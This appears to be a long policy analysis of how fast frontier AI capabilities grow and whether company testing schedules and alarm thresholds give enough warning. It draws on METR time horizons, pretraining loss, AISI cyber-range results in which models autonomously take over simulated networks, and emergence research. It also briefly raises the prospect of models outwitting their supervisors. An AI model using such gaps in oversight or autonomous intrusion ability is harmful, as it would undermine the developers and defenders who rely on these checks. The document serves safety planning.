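METR's measure avoids the problem of ranking people because it uses them only to time the tasks. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then gives the model the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from its length. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

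METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of this result. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the model is usually several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would be faster.

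*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results in March 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had reached about 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Combining the new results with the old ones for the earliest models gave the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

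But the newest models were improving faster than that trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, revisited her January 2026 forecast. At the time, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The seven-month trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

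By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about three and a half doublings. In the earlier example the margin between the alarm and the threshold was two doublings, so a company could not have told from this measurement whether its model was still below the alarm or already past the threshold. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

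METR then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The longer record shows a similar rate, since going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months takes five doublings, or one every four months. Cotra's original guess of 24 hours was quite close, although the change of tasks makes a direct comparison difficult.

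The two growth rates in the earlier example are METR's figures from March 2025, a doubling every 7 months, and November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months. A company that designed its tests and alarms around the March 2025 figure would have lost nearly all its usable warning within two years, even with an unchanged framework.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts at which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current pace. The trend is therefore a better guide to how long a margin will last than to when a model will reach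 a given threshold, such as 100 hours. The trend could still be biased, because METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling is equally hard. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of two doublings starting at 5 minutes would have been negligible.

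The horizon mostly describes software work. In January 2026 METR noted that horizons were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Models also do worse when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

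### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Both measures describe finished models. Developers build these in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in later training, largely by reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

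L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

so a model that gives higher probabilities to the tokens that really come next has a lower loss. Perplexity, e^L, expresses the same thing on another scale.

OpenAI kept its figures private until 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that companies should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and take it into account in their safety standards. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in the record, all of which OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. It reported that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the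 typical probability that models give to the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

This was surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of computing power. Progress should have slowed unless computing power or efficiency grew much faster. AI may have been speeding up the research itself, and Pachocki thought it could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, the 3.6-month doubling time may not last either, and companies should expect it to shorten.

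A less dramatic explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply within a few months the research and unused computing power it had accumulated over those two years. The record fits this quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The "slow" rate in METR's comparison may therefore come from a period when OpenAI was stuck. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

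Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its test sample is small. He doubts that this accounts for the acceleration, and a tokenization change in 2024 would not explain a break in 2026.

Finished models have not started improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. METR tentatively attributes the gap between loss and capability to differences in how well models use many tokens of output. Pretraining loss measures one prediction at a time, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, by contrast, models became far more capable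 while the loss hardly changed.

A company should therefore not put the sevenfold figure directly into the timing condition, but the loss may still be useful as an early signal. It is available before the later training begins, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, says it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A sudden improvement in the loss would give the company a reason to prepare before it has a finished model to test. But a low alarm threshold on pretraining loss would have missed most of the progress of 2023 to 2025.

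### One dangerous capability: cyberattack

A company can't use general measures to predict when a model will gain a particular dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests cyberattack ability more directly by building simulated company networks and checking whether a model can take them over without human help.

One of these networks, "The Last Ones", is small and weakly defended. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat it. On 1 December the institute published results for a much harder network, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Its staff had hardened Zero Energy against attack and had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and both did original security research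 in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company may have staff who notice intruders and shut them out. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended. The models might succeed considerably less often without that extra access or against a good security team.

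Even so, the change was fast. Suppose a company had set its alarm at The Last Ones and its threshold at Zero Energy. The two results were less than eight months apart. With the six-month test interval and one-month decision of the earlier example, the company would have had less than a month in the worst case to build its protections. If its alarm had instead been a single success on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol would not have set it off, and GPT-6 Astra would have done so by succeeding every time. A count of successes can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol had come, which is a good reason to set alarms on partial progress as well.

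### Compared with chess and Go

On technical benchmarks, general-purpose models went from the level of an average human to that of a domain expert in 29 months. Chess programs would have needed about 33 years to go from beginner to professional at their average speed, and Go programs took at least 28 years. General-purpose models are forecast to take 29 months to go from expert to top performer. That is much shorter than the 15 years chess programs would have needed to go from professional level to Kasparov's, but much longer than the five months between AlphaGo's first win against a professional and its win against Lee Sedol.

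These comparisons are rough, partly because the starting points differ. A chess beginner knows the rules, but the average human in the benchmark data may never have studied the subject, so a model trained on the textbooks can outscore that person without being good at reasoning. Chess programs also had to beat opponents who could adapt to them, while benchmark questions are the same for everyone, and some of the answers may be in the training data.

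The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress looks. The older record leans towards games that were unusually hard for computers, whereas modern test designers tend to pick tasks that AI is close to doing. METR, for example, says it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Tasks that would take AI another twenty years rarely get into the data, so progress on the tests is likely to look faster than progress on everything people do.

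Time horizons are even harder to compare with chess ratings, because they don't measure a position in the human range. An amateur may never finish a task that takes a professional 27 hours, and the best programmer may finish it in five. A doubling of the time horizon shows that models can do longer tasks, but not how many people they have overtaken. The cyber results test models against a network rather than comparing them with people, which makes them less useful for measuring crossing times but more useful for an if-then commitment. A company that has promised protections against cyberattack needs to know when a model can break into a well-defended network, even if the best human hacker could do it faster.

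## Are the jumps real, or do they come from the way capability is measured?

GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the Zero Energy network, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. That could be a jump in capability, but all-or-nothing scoring would give the same result if the older model had failed only at the last step. If apparent jumps come mainly from this kind of scoring, a company can get earlier warning by scoring partial progress. If capability itself jumps, finer scoring won't help, and the company needs a wider margin or has to hold back each new model until it has been tested.

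### The case for continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plans assume that large jumps are unlikely because general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

The assumption is that capability grows smoothly relative to inputs such as research effort, not relative to calendar time. If AI takes over much of the research, that effort could grow very quickly, and capability could grow just as quickly without violating the assumption. A company needs months to build protections, so smooth progress gives enough warning only if the inputs grow slowly enough.

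Part of the argument is that when thousands of people try to improve something, they divide the work into many smaller problems. If progress depends on solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. The ups and downs in progress on individual problems partly cancel out if progress on one can replace progress on another.

The rest of the evidence comes mostly from language models. Gadre and colleagues, whom the DeepMind researchers cite, used models with a twentieth of the computing power to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Owen predicted performance on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points. An error that large could easily exceed the margin between an alarm and a threshold.

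Scores on single tasks are less predictable. Even so, most reported jumps are smaller than 50 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct. Their two examples each followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation. They thought the best argument against continuous progress was that future models might gain many abilities at once on reaching some level of coherent reasoning. But they expected this effect to be small, because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely improve in jumps.

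Their plan can tolerate some surprises, provided that no model goes from incapable to reliable in one step, surprises are rare enough to handle at reasonable expense, and each affects only a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit the harm. If progress were less predictable, companies would need wider margins and repeated emergency efforts. In the extreme case, no company could afford to protect against everything its next model might be able to do. Developers would also lose the chance to find flaws in their safety methods on weaker models first.

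### Jumps in older technologies

The historical evidence comes largely from a study by AI Impacts (2015), last updated in 2021. The researchers examined 38 measures of technological progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. They called a lead of at least ten years a discontinuity and a lead of more than a hundred years a large one. They called a discontinuity "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

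*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities, five that caused smaller robust ones and 48 that caused less certain ones. The first atomic bombs, for example, represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. This share is a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust discontinuity.

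The study supports DeepMind's assumption better for general ability than for particular skills. There were 4.6 discontinuities per trend in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.3 in measures of how well a product did its main job. Capability thresholds concern particular skills, such as helping a novice make a weapon, so they may be more like single features than like main performance.

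A ten-year cutoff is also far too coarse for an if-then commitment. In the earlier example, the margin between the alarm and the threshold was two doublings, or 14 months of progress at the slower rate. A model could skip that whole margin and still fall far short of the study's cutoff. Even computer chess, one of the smoothest trends, had a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend.

Some of the large jumps came from gradual progress that had no effect until it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster for 16 years without changing the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump, made by intercontinental missiles, by watching rockets get faster. Similarly, a model may have nearly all the skills for an attack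 and still fail every test of the whole attack until it acquires the last skill. Bottlenecks limit the harm until then, as Shah and colleagues expect, but removing the last one can make all the other skills dangerous at once.

### The argument over "emergent" abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. These were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

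Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets credit only if all ten tokens of an answer are right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its score rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. Most of the suspected cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used exact-answer or multiple-choice scoring. With measures that gave partial credit, the curves became mostly smooth. Testing too few models, such as five spread over a vast range of sizes, can also make a smooth curve look like a step.

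The reply explained many of the original cases, but later experiments found jumps that remain even when scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of exam questions. It measured accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the error in all its probabilities. All three improved noticeably only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. A company can track its loss during training, but it won't know the level at which a new ability will appear.

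Chance can also make a jump appear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that, at each size, differed only in their random starting values. Performance rose steadily with size for some starting values and suddenly for others. At a given size, a model tended either to learn a skill or miss it, and the odds of learning it rose gradually with size. A graph with one model at each size can therefore show a sharp jump even though the odds change smoothly.

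Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside saved versions of the Pythia language models, which were trained from ten random starts at each of five sizes. On one task, continuing a repeated pattern, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training and then shot up between one saved version and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned it.

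The sudden improvement coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out relevant earlier words. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the model itself changed. However, the largest model had only 410 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the tasks involved predicting only one token. A cyberattack presumably requires many such abilities, and if a model learns them at different times, its overall skill at cyberattacks may still rise smoothly.

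### Thirty-two steps in a row

A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still be dangerous, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. For example, if taking over a network requires 32 steps, an attacker who completes only 31 of them does not take it over.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for such tasks. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, its chance of completing t steps in a row is p^t. For 32 steps, this gives:

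| Reliability per step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

As reliability rises from 90 to 98 percent, the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models and may have found a similar effect. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 training operations and then rose sharply. But the weaker models' results predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every step except the last. The researchers suggest that errors had accumulated over the steps.

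People who expect little warning of dangerous AI often make a more general version of this argument. A model's intelligence may grow gradually while its chance of outwitting its supervisors rises quickly from small to large. Several dangerous skills may also arrive close together if they depend on the same general ability. How quickly these changes happen depends on the speed of progress. In chess, going from an expected score of 10 percent against a given opponent to 90 percent takes about 760 Elo points. Chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and at that rate the change would take nearly 18 years.

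Success on the 32-step task would rise much faster. The number of steps that a model can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its reliability on each step. This number rises from 6.6 at 90 percent reliability to 34 at 98 percent, or about 2.4 doublings. If it grew as fast as METR's time horizons, the success rate on the 32-step task would take about 17 months to rise from 3 to 52 percent at the slower rate in the earlier example, and less than nine at the faster one. At the faster rate, a company that tested every six months would see the success rate rise from 3 percent at one test to 35 percent at the next.

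The company might not even notice the 3 percent success rate. In ten attempts, a model with that rate has only a 29 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The company would need 86 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a success. An attacker can also make 86 attempts if failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, so a low success rate does not always mean a low risk.

Counting completed steps gives an earlier signal than counting only complete successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both on The Last Ones, a 32-step test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the average rose from 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, while complete successes rose from none to three in ten attempts. If every step were equally hard, those averages would correspond to complete success rates of about 22 and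 46 percent. The actual rates were lower, probably because some of the later steps were harder than the rest, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that one mistake ruins the task. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple additions, along with the plan and all the necessary information, reliability fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though reasoning models did not. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes may also do much better than the formula predicts.

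Shah and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the worst harms require complex plans and therefore reliable models. This is less reassuring because a small gain in reliability matters most for long plans. They also concede that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may identify the smoother measure only after the jump.

### Where real jumps come from

A new training method can cause a real jump. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining computation to match early reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks. The difference can be greater on long tasks. In the addition experiment, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed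 more than 100.

Reasoning models may not explain the whole acceleration since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. But the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in time horizons began earlier, around February or March 2024, and several models without reasoning training also follow it. The Epoch comparison is stronger evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because it does not depend on when the trend changed.

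A large increase in training scale can also cause a jump. GPT-4 used roughly ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5, by Epoch AI's estimates, and made one of the rare jumps from guessing to near-mastery on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 then led the Epoch index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since February 2024 the leader has changed 17 times, usually within weeks and by smaller steps. The gap between one company's successive models can still be larger than these steps, because other companies' models may have led in between.

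Finally, better tools or instructions can make an existing model more capable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models in a basic setup with models in the best scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and divide up its work. In late 2024, outside developers' scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40 percent. The gap between basic setups and the best scaffolds has since narrowed.

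Raising the token budget alone can greatly increase measured capability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80 percent reliability, rose from about 2 to 14 hours when the token limit per task increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. That is 2.8 doublings, more than the margin in the earlier example. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

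### Which jumps more frequent testing can catch

Frequent testing works best against jumps that come from the way a task is scored. In the 32-step example, monthly tests at the faster rate would give success rates of about 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 35 percent, whereas tests six months apart would show only the first and last. The company would need enough attempts per test to measure the low rates, and new versions of its models to test.

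A company can test unfinished versions of a model when the jump comes from a larger training run. Suppose a new model will use ten times as much computation as the last one, and the company tests it at two, four and eight times the last model's total. If computation grows steadily over a three-month run, the tests come when the run is 20, 40 and 80 percent complete. An alarm at the second test would leave 54 days, and an alarm at the third would leave 18. Neither is enough time to build protections that take six months, but either would let the company stop before the model is finished. The tests may miss abilities that appear only in later training.

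A new training method is harder to catch because it can add much capability for little extra computation, so a rule that counts only raw computation might not require a test. Effective compute should include the improvement, but the company can't estimate how large the improvement is until it has tried the method. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows why later versions of the same model need tests too. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That difference might be luck, but the newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

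If an ability appears suddenly during training, as in the Pythia models, more frequent tests will find it sooner after it appears, but they won't warn of it beforehand unless some weaker sign comes first. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on models' internal workings, notes that changes inside a model need not coincide with changes in its behaviour. An internal change that came first could be such a sign, but researchers would have to know what to look for.

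Testing new models more often doesn't catch the capabilities that old models gain from better tools. The company can retest a released model with larger budgets and the best scaffolds it knows, but it can't test a technique that nobody has invented yet. Shah and colleagues worry particularly about a technique that outsiders discover and can apply through ordinary access to a model, since many users could then gain an untested capability at once. They generally see wide use as a good way to discover what a model can do, but the first person to discover a dangerous capability may be someone who wants to use it.

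## How often do companies test, and how far below the danger point are the alarms?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each initially committed to testing at fixed intervals, such as whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. All three have since replaced these intervals with rules that leave more to the company's judgement, and most tests are now due when a company is about to release a model. Where a rule still contains a number, it is usually six months. Anthropic's first policy also stated how far below the danger point its alarms were set, but none of the three current frameworks does.

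### The current rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets deadlines for reports rather than tests. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and its overall view of the danger from its models. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automating research.

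Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Google can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check, staff look at factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks after a round of post-training. They may also run short versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

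OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. An existing model may need new tests after a big change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, or after an update that proves unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk even before release, it chooses an unfinished version to test.

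OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published the new version yet. It has published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
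|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | None | None |
| New model | Analysis at release if significantly more capable | Full assessment before release | Tests before release |
| Updated model | Same rule as for a new model | Full assessment if the change is material and could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Tests if the gain is unexpectedly significant |
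| Internal models | Analysis within 30 days of deciding that sabotage or research risks are significantly greater | Risk review before high-risk internal use, for AI research and loss of control | Tests of agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Alarm below the threshold | None defined | Alert thresholds | Lower of two levels can serve as one |
| Size of the margin | Not given | Not given | Not given |

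The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a schedule. Under the Code, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The Code also asks for lighter tests during development, at trigger points that each company chooses, such as a set amount of time or training computation. The six-month limit applies to reassessing a report, which a company can do without repeating every test behind it.

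Other companies' rules vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies, though it uses older versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Magic, which develops coding models, chose a score of 50 percent on a public coding benchmark as the trigger for full testing for dangerous capabilities.

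Tying tests to releases works well while a company releases models often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a rule based on releases would have led to a test much sooner than a six-month schedule. The gap between tests grows when a company does not release a strong model, perhaps because it is worried about the model, but its staff keep using it.

The rules for internal models only partly close this gap. Anthropic's 30 days begin when the company decides that an internal model is significantly riskier, and it has no deadline for deciding. In the timing condition, the 30 days are added to the wait for a test and the time taken to decide. The rule also doesn't cover help with chemical and biological weapons, so a model that improved only in that area would not need an analysis until its release. Google requires protections against misuse only for outside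 releases, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to address misuse by its own employees.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add an earlier check, during training, before there is a finished model for staff to use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into a rule.

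### How the fixed steps disappeared

The first frameworks tied testing to growth in effective compute. OpenAI's, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's, from September 2023, called for them at every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024 and aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

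Anthropic found the three-month interval hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year, one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

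This argument is reasonable but incomplete. A test that badly underestimates a model can miss the alarm level altogether, and repeating it every three months may only repeat the mistake. By Bova and colleagues' formula, more sensitive tests make a missed alarm far less likely, which might justify waiting three more months. But a company can test both often and sensitively. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and adds slower, more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials, when it needs better evidence.

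The companies later dropped the remaining numbers. OpenAI's version 2 and Google's version 3.1 have no compute step. Anthropic kept the fourfold step until February 2026, when it rewrote its policy around Risk Reports.

A fixed interval lets people tell when a company has broken it. Anthropic could discover and report that it was three days late. If the rule instead requires a test after a material change, an outsider who suspected that a company had skipped one would have to show that the change was material, mostly from information that only the company has. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

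The case for judgement is that fixed steps may require a full round of tests for a model that has barely changed, or none for a model that has improved greatly with little extra computation. A good rule about material change would avoid both errors. But a company must already have measured a model to know whether it has changed materially, and Google's first check relies partly on general benchmarks. A model that had become much better at one dangerous skill, but only slightly better overall, might pass that check. The short dangerous-capability tests would probably catch it, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

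### The steps in months

To compare a compute step with a calendar interval, one has to assume a growth rate. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, an increase by a factor of k takes

12 × ln(k)/ln(G) months.

A growth rate of ten times a year is a convenient assumption, close to an example in Anthropic's policy in which three times more computation and three times better algorithms make effective compute grow ninefold in a year. Anthropic points out that if progress doubled in speed, the growth would be 81-fold, because a year would contain two ninefold increases. Tenfold growth would likewise become a hundredfold.

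| Increase in effective compute | At 10x a year | At 100x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 6x (Google, 2024) | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |

At tenfold growth, Anthropic's three-month limit and the six-month limit that replaced it would both have come before its fourfold compute step, so the step would have made no difference. If progress doubled in speed, though, the step would come after 3.6 months, before the six-month limit. A company that tests whenever either rule requires it automatically tests more often when progress speeds up. With the calendar alone, the company has to notice the acceleration and change the rule.

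METR's time horizons show how much capability can change within a calendar interval.

| Time between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 12 months | 3.3x | 10x |

At the faster rate, a company that tests every six months today can expect horizons to triple between tests, so a model that could complete two-hour tasks at one test might have a successor that completes six-hour tasks at the next. Six months at this rate brings almost as much progress as a year at the older one. In 2024, when Anthropic's teams were struggling with a three-month interval, horizons grew by perhaps a third or a half between tests.

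The twelve-month row matters because Google and OpenAI both promise to review their frameworks at least once a year. Google will review its framework sooner if it has reason to think it is no longer adequate. But a company that waited the full year could be using alarms it chose when horizons were a tenth as long.

Anthropic's reports can also lag behind its models. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. A change made just after the date covered by one report could therefore stay out of the Risk Reports for about seven months, unless it required an extra analysis. The delay mainly affects governments and others outside the company who also have to prepare, since Anthropic's staff may know about the change all along.

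### Why training computation became a poorer guide

Compute steps suited 2023, when companies improved their models mostly by training larger ones. By April 2025, OpenAI was releasing better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. It gave this faster pace as a reason to rely more on automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases.

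The first reasoning models show how badly a compute rule can fail. Epoch AI estimates that, on some benchmarks, their gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That is larger than any of the old steps and equals a year of growth at the rate assumed above. But a company counting effective compute would have had to test the models to discover this gain and learn that a test was due.

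Developers can also raise a model's performance after training has ended, for example with the larger token budgets that AISI tried. A test schedule based on training compute would not trigger a new test in that case. Testing at regular time intervals works better, as long as the company repeats the test with the larger budget and the latest tools. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the company says it will reassess its tests as techniques improve, but it does not say how often.

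Computation is still useful for planning. Before a training run begins, a company knows roughly how much computation the run will use, so it can schedule tests of unfinished versions. It can't do that with a rule about material change, because nobody can judge a change in a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Where the thresholds lie

The three companies set similar danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives such people meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches Google's threshold if it helps groups with low to medium resources in a way that would add to the expected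 harm "at severe scale".

Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's if it could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, in a well-funded team developing a new weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological weapon without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

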